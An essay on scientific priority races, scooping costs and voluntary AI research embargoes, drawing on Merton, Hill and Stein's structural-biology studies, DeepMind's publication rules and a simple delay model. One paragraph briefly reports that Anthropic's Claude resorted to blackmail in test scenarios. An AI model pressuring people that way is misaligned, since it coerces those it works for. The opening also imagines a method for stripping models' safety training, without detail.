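# Scientific credit, priority races and the early end of voluntary AI research embargoes

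## Why scientists race to be first, and what an embargo asks them to give up

In a voluntary embargo, a researcher, team or company chooses to delay publishing a finding, though no law requires it. Suppose a team of machine-learning researchers finds an inexpensive way to strip the safety training out of widely used language models. They think publishing now would help people misuse those models, so they agree to wait six months while the developers look for a fix. In the second month, another group's questions at a workshop lead one of them to suspect that the group is close to the same method. If that group publishes first, the method will be public anyway, and the team will lose much of the credit for finding it.

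The team in this example is the *holder*, the person or group withholding a finding. It risks losing *priority*, which is recognition as the first to have made a discovery. Other researchers usually give priority to whoever publishes first. If the other group reaches the result independently and publishes first, it has *scooped* the team.

Researchers withhold AI findings for two main reasons. One is that other people could misuse the result. Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, reports that OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 that year because it worried about misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated abuse and spam. The other reason is that the result could speed up AI development by showing competitors how to build more capable systems before anyone knows how to make them safe. Crootof also points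 out that a researcher can always release work later but can never take it back, which strengthens both reasons. Even so, waiting is a much greater sacrifice for researchers than this suggests, because of the way scientists earn their living.

### Recognition as property

The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the classic account of why priority matters to scientists. Stein, in *The Economics of Science*, a set of lecture slides, quotes his 1957 remark that "property rights in science become whittled down to just this one", meaning other people's recognition of the scientist's part in producing the result. An inventor with a patent can charge for the use of an invention or forbid it, but a scientist who publishes a theorem or a measurement can do neither and keeps only the credit. Scientists therefore claim a discovery by publishing it, which also gives the knowledge away. Barba Navaretti,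 Dasgupta and colleagues (1996), in *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge*, call this arrangement a remarkable social invention.

Scientists can then turn the credit into rewards such as promotions, grants and prizes. Ryan Hill, who studies scientific incentives at Northwestern University's business school, says in Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* that he earns credit he can convert into a university salary only if people recognise that he made novel discoveries.

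Merton thought this reward explained some of scientists' less attractive habits. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he lists secrecy early in an inquiry, for fear that somebody else will get there first, and a steady flow of premature papers meant to stake a claim. He also noticed that scientists rarely admit to caring about priority. A colleague described the surgeon W. S. Halsted, for example, as indifferent to it. About twenty pages later in the book where Merton found that description, Halsted insists in a letter that he anticipated another man's work on cocaine as an anaesthetic by five or six years. Merton's rule of thumb was that when a biographer denies that a scientist cared about priority, the biography will probably show him fighting over it a few pages later. If Merton was right, a holder's sincere assurance that credit does not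 matter is weak evidence that an embargo will last.

Researchers routinely keep quiet about unfinished work because silence protects their lead. An embargo requires them to stay silent after the result is ready, when silence puts that lead at risk.

### Rivals are the normal case

None of this would trouble a holder who could count on being alone, but Merton's work on multiple discovery, in which scientists independently find the same thing, suggests that holders seldom can. According to Stein, Merton collected 264 such cases in a 1961 paper. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had already listed about 150 in 1922. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* cites one of the best known, the nearly simultaneous patent applications of Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray for the telephone. In a passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton argued that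 all discoveries are in principle multiples, and that those made only once need special explanation.

He explained multiples by arguing that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem. AI research seems to meet those conditions unusually well, because many groups read the same preprints, train similar models and test them on the same public benchmarks. The team in the opening example probably started from papers that its rival has also read.

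A list of 264 cases does not give a rate, because nobody knows how many discoveries it was drawn from. Merton conceded in 1963 that historians usually know of the scientists who succeeded but not of those who worked on the same problem and failed. He added that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that were still poorly understood. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) study more than 40 million journal articles. They count a multiple discovery when several papers independently displace the same earlier paper, meaning that later authors cite the new papers instead. Their results support Merton's central claim that discoveries arise from their historical setting more than from individual genius. Their measure is looser than his, since two papers can displace the same predecessor without containing the same result.

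Li and colleagues also found that some discoveries have far more co-discoverers than Merton's model of multiples would allow. Merton had used a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events occurring at random around a fixed average rate, but the data have a long tail. The average risk of losing the race is therefore a poor guide for a team withholding a result. The risk may be much higher than average if many others are working on the same question, and very low if the result is an odd one in a neglected area.

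### What the public gains from the race

The main argument against weakening the priority rule to encourage restraint comes from economics. Dasgupta and David (1985), in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, examined priority as a way of distributing rewards among scientists and asked how well it fits with the norm that scientists disclose what they find. Barba Navaretti and colleagues, who draw heavily on that work and a 1994 sequel, set out the reasoning as a problem of contracts.

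The public pays for research but cannot observe how hard a researcher works. If it paid a fixed fee, researchers would collect it whether or not they produced anything of interest, and if it paid for effort, a lazy researcher could falsely claim to have worked hard. Other scientists can check a published result, so the reward has to depend on results. It also has to go mainly to the winner, because once somebody has announced a discovery, a loser could copy it and claim to have reached it independently, and the public usually cannot tell how far behind the losers were. Rewarding only the winner would put all the risk on individual scientists, so in practice they receive a basic wage, often for teaching, plus bonuses for coming first.

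The priority rule benefits the public by making scientists work hard and disclose what they find, since they cannot collect the bonus for a finding they keep secret. Quick disclosure lets other specialists check a discovery for errors, and lets people with the means to exploit it do so when the discoverer cannot. Barba Navaretti and colleagues observe that society does not care who makes a discovery, while each scientist cares a great deal. The priority rule makes that private concern serve the public interest. AcaWiki's *Toward a new economics of science*, a summary of the 1994 paper, reports that Dasgupta and David regarded the system as a delicate balance, in which even small changes might have unintended bad effects.

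This argument counts against embargoes only where disclosure does good, as it does for most findings. When publication would mainly help attackers, it is a defect of the priority rule that it draws out results quickly. But nobody can remove the reward for dangerous findings alone, because somebody has to judge which findings are dangerous, and the holder, who knows most about the finding, may have other motives for keeping it secret. An organisation can overstate a security risk to justify secrecy that serves its own interests, which Crootof calls the pretext problem. Weakening the reward for priority across the board would therefore slow a great deal of harmless and useful work to delay a small amount of hazardous work.

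The rule could be loosened in a narrower way. The economists argue for rewarding only the winner partly because a runner-up cannot prove independent discovery, so a scientist who could prove it, for instance with a sealed and dated record, might keep some claim to credit without publishing at once. The rule is also less harsh in practice than in the economists' model, since runners-up keep a good share of the citations in the one field that Stein has measured closely.

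### How AI researchers earn credit

In *Priority of discovery in the life sciences*, Vale and Hyman describe two steps in making a priority claim. The first is disclosure, in which the scientist releases the discovery to the worldwide community. The second is validation, in which other scientists assess whether it is accurate and important. They write that in biology, publishing a journal article has traditionally accomplished both at once.

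AI researchers have largely separated disclosure from validation. They disclose results on arXiv, a free online server for preprints, papers that have not yet gone through peer review. The server puts a public date on each one, and a finished manuscript can be online within days. Validation comes later, mostly from conferences. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the best known in machine learning, have roughly the standing of leading journals in other sciences, and their reviewers take some months to accept or reject a paper. Meanwhile, other groups cite the preprint when they use its method or compare their own against it, often from the day it appears. University committees and company laboratories look at the whole record when they hire. A doctoral student may enter the job market with only a handful of papers, so one missing paper can change how the record looks.

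This arrangement makes six months of silence more conspicuous than it would be elsewhere. Structural biologists confidentially deposit the protein structures they have solved before the corresponding article comes out, and Stein gives a mean of 6.5 months between deposit and public release. Biologists who finish a structure expect to wait about that long, as do their rivals, whereas an AI team that waits six months has rivals who can post within the week.

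The field's norms also encourage open publication. Crootof writes that early leaders of machine learning deliberately created an expectation of openness so that others could evaluate each advance and build on it. Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, counts the move to open-access publication on arXiv among the field's major successes. It also warns that a researcher who tries to publish responsibly can lose professional credit if she holds back an insight for fear of misuse and has no way to register it without publishing it in full.

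### How an embargo ends early, and who bears the cost

An embargo can fail when the holder publishes before the agreed date for fear that somebody else is about to. Charles Darwin is the famous example of such haste, though his delay had nothing to do with safety. According to Kellogg Insight, he quickly published *On the Origin of Species* after learning that Alfred Russel Wallace had conceived a nearly identical theory. An embargo can also fail when a rival publishes the same result while the holder is still waiting.

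An embargo can end early because the holder fears that a rival will publish first, or because a rival does. A holder who publishes out of fear may be wrong about the rival, in which case a hazardous result becomes public months early only because of worry about credit. A reliable way of protecting that credit might have prevented this. When a rival publishes first, protecting the holder's credit would not have kept the finding secret, but it would have spared the holder the loss, which might make the next holder more willing to wait. Partnership on AI describes a worse outcome, in which an organisation delays a release to work on safeguards and a competitor uses the interval to launch a similar system without them.

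Some holders plan for this. Partnership on AI uses the term "evented release" for holding work back until some outside event occurs, such as another group coming close to publishing similar work. Such a plan at least makes explicit what would end the embargo. But the holder has to guess how close the other group is and cannot easily ask, because merely revealing that a result exists can help a rival by showing that the problem has a solution. Barba Navaretti and colleagues cite an estimate that by the end of 1947 perhaps twenty-five organisations could have built a transistor knowing only that it was possible.

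The transistor also shows how an employer can decide to keep a discovery secret while its researchers bear the risk of losing credit. A group at Bell Laboratories made the discovery in late December 1947. The company wanted time to understand the device well enough to file patents, while two of the inventors, John Bardeen and Walter Brattain, wanted to establish priority with a paper in the *Physical Review*. Bell Laboratories kept the discovery secret for about seven months, until just before the paper was published. Its motive was commercial, but an AI company that withholds a hazardous result puts its staff in much the same position, because the company chooses the embargo and the researcher who would have been named on the paper must follow it as a condition of employment.

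Stein summarises a 2004 study by Scott Stern, who surveyed biologists holding several job offers and compared the salaries with the scientific freedom each job allowed, including permission to publish. The results suggest that the biologists accepted about 20 percent less pay for more freedom. The figure covers several freedoms and comes from biology, so it doesn't show how much pay AI researchers would give up for permission to publish. Still, the study makes it plausible that an employer with strict publication rules has to compensate researchers for them somehow. Partnership on AI worries that such employers will lose candidates, and gives the example of a talented young researcher who picks an organisation with no review of risky work because publishing everything is better for her career.

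An embargo can burden some members of a team more than others, even when the team chooses it. A professor with a permanent post and a long list of papers can wait six months, but a student on the same team who is about to look for a job may not be able to, and may have had little say in the decision. A company can promote or pay a researcher for work that nobody outside has seen, which a university team mostly cannot do. That helps her only while she stays, because her next employer cannot read the paper.

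## What researchers lose by coming second or staying silent

A team that keeps quiet about a finding risks a rival publishing it first. Even if no rival does, the team goes without the paper for as long as it stays silent. Economists have closely measured the losses from coming second in one area of biology. The evidence on losses from silence is much thinner and comes mostly from press reports about AI companies.

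### The price of second place

The *priority premium* is the extra credit a team gets for publishing first rather than second. It is hard to measure because two teams rarely carry out exactly the same project, and researchers often abandon a project once a rival has published, leaving no trace of it. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, got around both problems by studying structural biology. Most teams in that field use the same technique to work out the three-dimensional shape of a known protein, so two teams working on one protein should reach the same answer. Biologists also deposit their results confidentially in an archive called the Protein Data Bank before publication, which let Hill and Stein see finished projects that never became papers.

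The study counted a race whenever two teams had independently deposited the same protein, or a very similar one, before either structure became public. The team whose structure came out first won. The losing team had finished without seeing the winner's work, so it would probably have been first without that rival. Between 1999 and 2017 there were 1,611 such races, involving about 5 percent of all projects.

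In one race, teams at Leiden University and the University of California, Irvine, worked on the same enzyme complex. Leiden collected its experimental data seven months before Irvine did, but Irvine deposited its structure on 27 March 2013, a week before Leiden. Irvine's structure became public in June, and its paper appeared in *Science*. Leiden's structure followed in August, with a paper in the less prominent *Journal of Molecular Biology*. Over the next five years, other scientists cited the Irvine paper 52 times and the Leiden paper 39 times.

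That result was fairly typical. Across all the races, losing papers received 21 percent fewer citations over five years and were nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in one of the field's ten leading journals. They were 24 percent less likely to rank among the most-cited tenth of papers from their year. But about 88 percent of winning projects led to a published paper, and the rate for losing projects was only 2.6 percentage points lower. The losing paper still received about 44 percent of the pair's combined citations.

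Winners came from the world's top 50 universities somewhat more often than losers did, and teams from those universities might have attracted more citations anyway. When Hill and Stein adjusted for the teams' records and affiliations, the estimated citation loss fell from about 25 percent to 21 percent, so the differences they could observe explain only a small part of the gap.

Journal editors and reviewers seem to impose most of the penalty. When both papers reached ranked journals, the losing paper received 16 percent fewer citations, but the gap shrank to 4 percent once Hill and Stein controlled for the journal. Losing papers sometimes appeared in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*, but 90 percent of those were already under review when the rival's structure came out.

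The size of the loss also depends on how far behind the loser is. Losing papers whose structures came out within a month of the winner's had no fewer citations, while those about eight months behind had roughly half as many. Hill and Stein warn that teams partly choose how long to take, so the difference may partly reflect weaker projects taking longer. A researcher with a finished manuscript under embargo can publish within days of being scooped, and on this evidence might lose little. One who keeps waiting for the agreed date, perhaps because their version contains more dangerous detail than the rival's, could lose much more. AI researchers may also do worse than the biologists, because the biologists' dated deposits showed that they had not copied the winner.

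Teams that were scooped before depositing their structures could adapt more than teams scooped afterwards. They took about 1.4 years longer over their projects, and they tended to add further proteins and write more about what the protein does. Their papers still received 28 percent fewer citations than the winners'. A researcher scooped while withholding a finding could likewise turn it into a broader paper, but would have to give up the chance to publish soon after the rival.

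### Who loses most

Hill and Stein also followed the competing scientists for five years after each race and found that those on losing teams received 20 percent fewer citations to their later work, not counting the racing paper itself. The loss was 34 percent for novices, who had published their first paper no more than seven years before the race, and 16 percent for veterans. Novices on losing teams were also 12 percent less likely to publish again in the life sciences during those five years. Over ten years, the estimated effects were smaller and too imprecise to show whether the damage lasts.

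These results support the worry that a student has more to lose from an embargo than the professor who proposes it. They also suggest that counting the citations to one paper understates what the student risks.

A team's reputation also affects its share of the credit. Hill and Stein divided the teams into those with stronger and weaker records, based on the citations that their past work and affiliations would predict. When two teams of similar standing raced, the winner took about 55 percent of their combined citations. When a high-reputation team beat a low-reputation one, it took 65 percent. When the low-reputation team won, it took only 46 percent, less than the team it had beaten. The structures were of similar technical quality, so better science from the high-reputation teams does not seem to explain the difference.

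If readers of AI papers behave in the same way, an embargo is much less risky for a well-known laboratory than for an obscure one. If a little-known group scoops a well-known laboratory, the laboratory may still get most of the attention. An unknown group that waits and loses to a famous laboratory can expect about a third of the citations. Asking everyone to wait the same six months would therefore be hardest on the researchers with the least recognition.

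### What scientists expect to lose

Researchers holding back a result have to act on what they believe about these risks. In September 2019 Hill and Stein emailed nearly 9,000 people who had recently published structural-biology papers, and 822 responded. The survey asked them to imagine having just completed a very promising project and to estimate the chance that a rival would publish it first. It then asked what would happen to their own paper if a rival did so in *Science*.

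The question described an unusually important project whose authors lost the race early in the review process. Hill and Stein therefore compared the answers with all the projects in the archive and with a smaller set that matched the question more closely.

| | Scientists' average estimate | Measured, all projects | Measured, closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped before publication | 27% | 3% | 8% |
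| Chance of still publishing if scooped | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Loss of citations compared with the winner | 59% | 21% | 13.5% |

The scientists were too pessimistic on every count. Their beliefs imply an expected citation loss of about 16 percent (the chance of being scooped multiplied by the loss of citations), compared with about 1 percent in the closest match and even less across all projects. Part of the difference may come from the definition of a scoop. Hill and Stein counted only teams that had solved the same or a very similar protein, while respondents may also have been thinking of rival papers that overlapped more loosely. Only about 9 percent of the scientists surveyed replied, and those who worry about rivals may have been more likely to do so.

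The 3 percent covers only the few months between deposit and release, when teams are already publishing as fast as the journals allow. An embargo adds months in which the risk keeps growing, so the 3 percent understates the risk of an embargo. But the survey suggests that many holders would overestimate the danger, and that accurate figures for their own field might make some of them more patient.

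### Rushed work

Competition also affects how carefully scientists work before they have anything to withhold. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used the same archive to study this effect on quality. They ranked proteins by promise, meaning the citations a scientist could have predicted before starting, from facts such as how many papers others had already written about the protein. They compared proteins near the top with those near the bottom.

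The promising proteins were about 60 percent more likely to end up in a race. Teams finished them more than two months sooner, but the quality of the work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower on an index of how finely the experiment resolved the structure and how well the model fitted the data. Individual senior scientists tended to do poorer work on their more promising projects, so the result is not just due to careless people choosing fashionable proteins.

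Promising proteins might also be harder to solve. To separate the effects of difficulty and haste, Hill and Stein compared other teams with structural-genomics groups, which are publicly funded to map as wide a range of proteins as possible. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, while other teams publish on more than four-fifths, so priority matters less to them. Their work was about as good as other teams' on unpromising proteins but clearly better on promising ones. Hill and Stein infer that competition makes teams finish the most promising structures about four months faster and lowers the quality of those structures by 0.4 standard deviations. They consider this estimate conservative because the structural-genomics groups may also care somewhat about priority.

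A survey experiment produced similar results. Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to imagine a project and randomly told them either that a rival was very likely or that they were almost certainly alone. Those with a likely rival said they would submit after 11 months on average, compared with 17 months for the others. They planned only 3.4 percent fewer quality checks, although scientists may be reluctant to admit in a survey that they would check their work less carefully. Hill and Stein asked researchers in other fields, from ecology to optics, the same questions and received 8,237 complete responses. In every field, researchers planned to finish sooner when they expected a rival.

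Haste matters for embargoes because a team has to notice that a finding is dangerous before it can decide to withhold it. Hill and Stein did not study this judgement, but a team that has cut six months from its timetable has less time to ask who might misuse the result. Teams hurry most on the most promising projects, which may also be the ones where that question matters most.

### How far the figures apply to AI

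Both studies measured races in structural biology, and the wider survey did not cover computer science. The 21 percent loss of citations is a useful reference point for AI, but not an estimate of what AI researchers lose.

Hill and Stein say that another field would show the same rushing only if its researchers agree on which projects are promising, lose something by coming second, and produce better work when they take longer. Much of AI research seems to meet these conditions, especially where groups compete on a public benchmark and can all see which improvements would attract attention. The conditions fit less well where a researcher is exploring a question nobody else has thought to ask.

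AI results are usually more open-ended than protein structures. Two groups can publish on the same weakness in language models but use different attacks, test different systems and offer different explanations, so readers may have good reason to cite both. The group that comes second should therefore lose less. But some findings, such as a single trick that removes a model's safeguards, are more like protein structures, and a second paper describing the same trick adds little. Unfortunately, a trick like that is also the sort of result a team might withhold.

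Preprints give readers more influence, and editors less, over how much a paper loses by coming second. About 80 percent of the structural biologists in the survey said they rarely or never circulate a paper before a journal publishes it, which leaves editors with great influence over what readers see. Readers of AI papers have more influence over how credit is shared because they cite preprints before any conference has accepted them, but the effect on the second paper is hard to predict. It may do worse than in biology if readers cite whichever preprint they saw first, or better if they treat two papers posted a few weeks apart as simultaneous discoveries.

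AI research also moves quickly. Eight months after a rival's paper, other groups may have improved on the method or replaced it, and nobody may still be interested in the scooped team's version. A team that withholds its work under an embargo can lose in this way even if nobody scoops it, because its result may be out of date when the embargo ends. Structural biologists face less of this risk, since a well-determined protein structure stays useful for years.

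Rushed AI papers are probably easier to correct than rushed protein structures. Improving a poor structure usually means repeating the whole experiment, and Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion on such improvements since 1971. AI researchers can often rerun another group's published code for far less, unless the result depends on training a very large model. But if a group rushes to publish a dangerous method, a later paper cannot undo the publication.

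### DeepMind's six-month rule

Company researchers may have no say in how long they stay silent. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), they described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, and said the restrictions were meant to protect the company's lead in AI.

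ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, which summarises the newspaper's report, says DeepMind refused to publish some papers that contained sensitive information about its Gemini language models or comparisons that made them look bad. One researcher called not being allowed to publish a "career killer". That remark is about being barred from publishing, rather than the six-month delay. A researcher whose paper comes out half a year late can still list it when she next looks for a job, if nobody has scooped her. If the company never releases the paper, she has nothing to show another employer, and her loss is far greater than the 21 percent that scooped biologists suffered.

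DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider research community. ITdaily reports that the company acknowledged the change in policy. But a current researcher told the newspaper that they could not imagine the company now releasing the Transformer paper, the 2017 article in which Google researchers described the design that most language models still use. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* repeats this remark.

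Publishing that paper helped Google's competitors build their products, which is a good commercial reason not to publish similar work, but it also made the paper's authors famous. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that Google paid more than $2 billion to bring one of them, Noam Shazeer, and part of his start-up's team into the company, and that he left for OpenAI in June 2026. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-prediction system AlphaFold, announced two days later that he was moving to Anthropic. Both men had built their reputations on work that the whole field could read. They can keep those reputations through several years without publishing, while a researcher who joins a company under strict publication rules may never get the chance to build one.

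The Next Web notes that DeepMind's silence could bring other researchers more attention, because DeepMind's enormous citation counts had overshadowed them. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, head of the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, told the publication that the harm would far outweigh this benefit, because researchers everywhere would have less access to DeepMind's work.

### Did the rules drive researchers away?

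If researchers lose a great deal by staying silent, some will probably leave employers that require it. According to ITdaily, several people told the *Financial Times* that DeepMind's publication restrictions were their direct reason for leaving. Later hiring figures show that the laboratory's position weakened, but they don't show how much the restrictions contributed.

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that DeepMind hired about twelve people into research and advanced engineering jobs for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025 the ratio was 3 to 1 at Meta, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 22 to 1 at Anthropic. DeepMind's share of hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26. The figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that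 used public information to track 20,900 people in these kinds of jobs at ten companies.

Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers suggested the rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. The timing is weak evidence, because much else was changing. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, another of its laboratories, in 2023 and turned more of its effort towards Gemini. One former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory but ended up building products. A researcher might leave over that change even if she could publish all her work.

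The current and former staff who spoke to Nolan also described large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, the appeal of pre-IPO shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, sinking morale, and frustration over Google's place in the AI race. Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) adds delays to a major Gemini model and an open dispute with staff over defence contracts. DeepMind's share of hires fell partly because its rivals were growing faster. OpenAI's research and engineering staff grew by about 97 percent a year and Anthropic's by 152 percent, while DeepMind's grew by 27 percent.

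Zeki's breakdown by speciality gives slightly better evidence. Specialists in language models and systems that combine text with images or sound made up 19.2 percent of the people who left DeepMind in the latest year, but only 15.6 percent of those who joined. The embargo applies to generative AI, so its effects should appear roughly here. But competitors also make these specialists the most tempting offers. DeepMind has also lost 13 of the 29 people who wrote the main AlphaFold paper, though the reported embargo did not single out their field. Some may have left because DeepMind had moved them to other projects, as it had most of the paper's original authors.

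Where the leavers went also suggests that publication rules were not the main cause. In the latest year, 60 percent went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, which also keep commercial secrets. Researchers who cared most about publishing freely would have had more reason to choose a university. The rules probably pushed some people out and made others more willing to accept offers, but nobody has separated their effect from those of money and the shift towards products.

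### Safety or commercial advantage

DeepMind's six-month embargo is about as long as a team might wait for safety reasons, but the scientists who described it to the *Financial Times* gave a commercial motive. This illustrates Crootof's pretext problem, because the same rules that keep a dangerous method from attackers can also hide an embarrassing result from customers.

The problem is worse when a paper explains how to make a model more capable, because commercial caution and safety can both be reasons to withhold it. Publication might help competitors and also speed up a dangerous race. Somebody who wants AI to develop more slowly might welcome the delay whatever the company's motive, but the company goes on using the method itself, so its silence protects its lead by slowing down everybody else.

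Withholding unflattering comparisons is much harder to justify on safety grounds. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports researchers' claims that DeepMind held back work in which Google's models performed worse than others. Publishing such a comparison would rarely help an attacker and could help customers choose a more reliable product.

DeepMind also held back research on weaknesses in the models of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, according to Sherwood News. Delay can be justified in such cases, because attackers could exploit a weakness before OpenAI had fixed it. Researchers usually handle this through *coordinated disclosure*, in which they first tell the people who can fix the flaw and then publish on an agreed later date. But ITdaily reports that DeepMind blocked some papers on other companies' systems because it did not want to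 appear "hostile". That concern would remain after the competitor had fixed its model, so it provides no natural date for publication. Both outlets are summarising the same *Financial Times* report, which relied largely on unnamed sources, so their agreement should not count as independent confirmation.

Commercial secrecy can be legitimate, since a company that gives all its research to competitors may decide to fund less of it. But if universities and conferences gave researchers credit for withholding dangerous work, companies could claim that credit for papers they had withheld to protect a product. A credible system would need someone outside the company to check what the danger was and when it would pass.

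Companies leave some safety research unpublished for a mix of ordinary reasons. Writing a paper takes time that the same people could spend on the next model, and many results are too small to justify the effort. Some work is hazardous, such as a detailed account of how to defeat a model's safeguards. Other work may improve both safety and capability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began partly as a way to make AI follow human intentions and later helped turn language models into popular products.

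Companies may also keep safety findings private because disclosure can hurt them. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had resorted to blackmail in test scenarios, and some of the news coverage treated the behaviour as a fault peculiar to Claude. A competitor that found the same behaviour in its own model could conclude that it was better to say nothing. Other companies might then spend months rediscovering the problem, or release models without a safeguard that somebody had already developed. In such a case an embargo would harm the public by delaying publication.

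There is some evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic also leave safety work unpublished, though it does not establish that either has a fixed delay like DeepMind's. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work had not been published. A former policy researcher there said that publishing required a growing number of approvals, and that it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. Former members of OpenAI's safety teams have given differing accounts of how free they were to publish. Anthropic researchers have said that they are generally free to publish, and that teams weigh a paper's usefulness against the work of writing it. Most of these accounts are informal and anonymous, but they suggest that a safety researcher's public record can depend as much on her employer's priorities and the time available for writing as on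 any judgement that her findings are dangerous.

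## How the fear of being beaten shortens a delay

A researcher who is voluntarily withholding a result can reconsider the embargo every month, weighing the harm that further delay would prevent against the damage it would do to her career. The simple model below measures both in the same units. Its values are invented and it does not come from the research literature, but it shows which of her beliefs shorten the delay most.

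### Weighing one more month

Let V be the value to the holder of publishing first, in citations, job prospects or anything else she cares about. If a rival scoops her, she loses a share s of that value. The *rediscovery rate*, λ, is the chance per month that someone else finds and publishes the withheld result. She therefore expects to lose λ × s × V to rivals each month she waits.

She also pays a monthly career cost, c, for going without the paper, whether or not she has rivals.

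Against these costs stands h, the harm that a month of silence prevents, as the holder weighs it. If V is 100 and h is 3, she would give up 3 percent of the value of publishing first to prevent one month of harm. A holder who cares little about strangers has a low h even when her finding is very dangerous. She keeps waiting as long as

h > λ·s·V + c

and publishes once that stops being true. Usually h falls with time, because developers fix the flaw or replace the models that have it. If it falls steadily while the costs stay the same, the two sides cross only once, so she loses nothing by deciding one month at a time.

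The holder bears the whole loss on the right-hand side, while most of the benefit on the left goes to other people. An embargo therefore depends on how much she cares about those people and what she believes about her rivals.

### Fourteen months or none

Suppose V is 100, c is 0.5, and h starts at 3 and falls by 10 percent a month. For λ and s, Hill and Stein's survey gives a pessimistic pair of values, a 27 percent chance of a scoop and a 59 percent loss, and their measurements give a milder pair, a 3 percent chance and a 21 percent loss. Structures usually become public two to six months after biologists deposit them, so the model spreads each chance of a scoop over four months.

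If the risk of being scooped is a constant λ per month, the chance of it happening within four months is 1 − e^(−4λ). A 27 percent chance corresponds to a λ of about 0.0787, or 7.9 percent a month, and a 3 percent chance to about 0.0076, or 0.8 percent a month.

A holder who believes the surveyed figures expects to lose 0.0787 × 59 + 0.5, or about 5.1, for each month she waits. The harm she prevents by waiting, h, is worth only 3 to her, so she publishes at once. With the measured figures, she expects to lose 0.0076 × 21 + 0.5, or about 0.66 a month, and she waits about 14 months for h to fall to that level. The finding is equally dangerous in both cases, and she cares about the danger equally.

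| Chance of a scoop in four months | Loss if scooped | Monthly cost of waiting | How long she waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% (believed) | 59% (believed) | 5.1 | Publishes at once |
| 27% (believed) | 21% (measured) | 2.2 | 3 months |
| 3% (measured) | 59% (believed) | 0.95 | 11 months |
| 3% (measured) | 21% (measured) | 0.66 | 14 months |
| Any | None | 0.5 | 17 months |

A frightened holder waits much longer if she learns the true chance of being scooped, even if she still overestimates the loss. Learning only the true loss lengthens her delay less. Caring more about the harm has surprisingly little effect. If h starts at 6 instead of 3, a holder who believes both surveyed figures still publishes after about six weeks.

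In the last row, her credit is completely protected, so s is zero. A frightened holder would then wait 17 months instead of publishing at once, while one who already knew the measured figures would wait only about three months longer than before. Protecting priority should therefore lengthen the delay most for holders who fear their rivals, whether or not that fear is justified.

Credit protections do not reduce c, the monthly career cost of waiting. If that cost is 1 for a student instead of 0.5, she waits about nine months on the measured figures and a little over ten with her credit fully protected. For her to wait longer, someone would have to give her something to show an employer in the meantime.

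V, c and h are invented and the other figures come from biology, so the lengths in the table are not predictions. With the Hill and Stein figures that most closely match their survey question, an 8 percent chance of a scoop and a 13.5 percent loss, the wait shortens only to about 13 months, which is still much longer than the frightened holder's.

### Rivals who are also deciding

So far λ has been a fixed number, but a rival with the same result is also deciding when to publish, and may hurry for fear that the holder will publish first. Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti (2017) study such races in *Researcher's Dilemma*. In their model, researchers have breakthroughs in private and choose how long to let an idea mature before disclosing it and claiming priority. Economists call this a preemption game, because each player would like to wait but wants to move before the other does. When two similar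 researchers compete, only one pair of strategies is an equilibrium, meaning that neither researcher would want to change strategy alone.

Bobtcheff and colleagues assume that the winner takes all the credit. Hill and Stein adapted the model to give the runner-up a share. In their version, scientists publish sooner when a rival is more likely to exist, when the two probably started at about the same time, and when the winner's share of the credit is larger.

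Hill and Stein also give an exact rule for when a scientist should stop working. Let a be the credit for coming first, b the credit for coming second, g the chance that a rival has started the same project, and Δ the most by which the two starting dates could differ. The scientist should stop when another month would improve the paper, in proportion to its present quality, by no more than

r + g(a − b) / (Δ(2a − g(a − b)))

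where r is the rate at which she discounts later rewards. The long term is the risk of being scooped, so it does the same job as λ·s in the simpler model.

Suppose a scientist has a rival who started within twelve months of her, before or after. If coming second loses her 21 percent of the credit, each month of delay reduces her expected credit by about 1 percent. That monthly loss rises to 3.5 percent if coming second loses her 59 percent of the credit, and to more than 8 percent if the winner takes it all. A scientist who wrongly believes the winner takes all the credit will stop improving her paper much too soon.

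An embargo is harder to sustain than careful work. In these models, a scientist who takes longer over her work gets a better paper, but a scientist under embargo has already finished hers. Unless she uses the time to extend the work, another month adds almost nothing to the paper, and only her concern for other people keeps her waiting.

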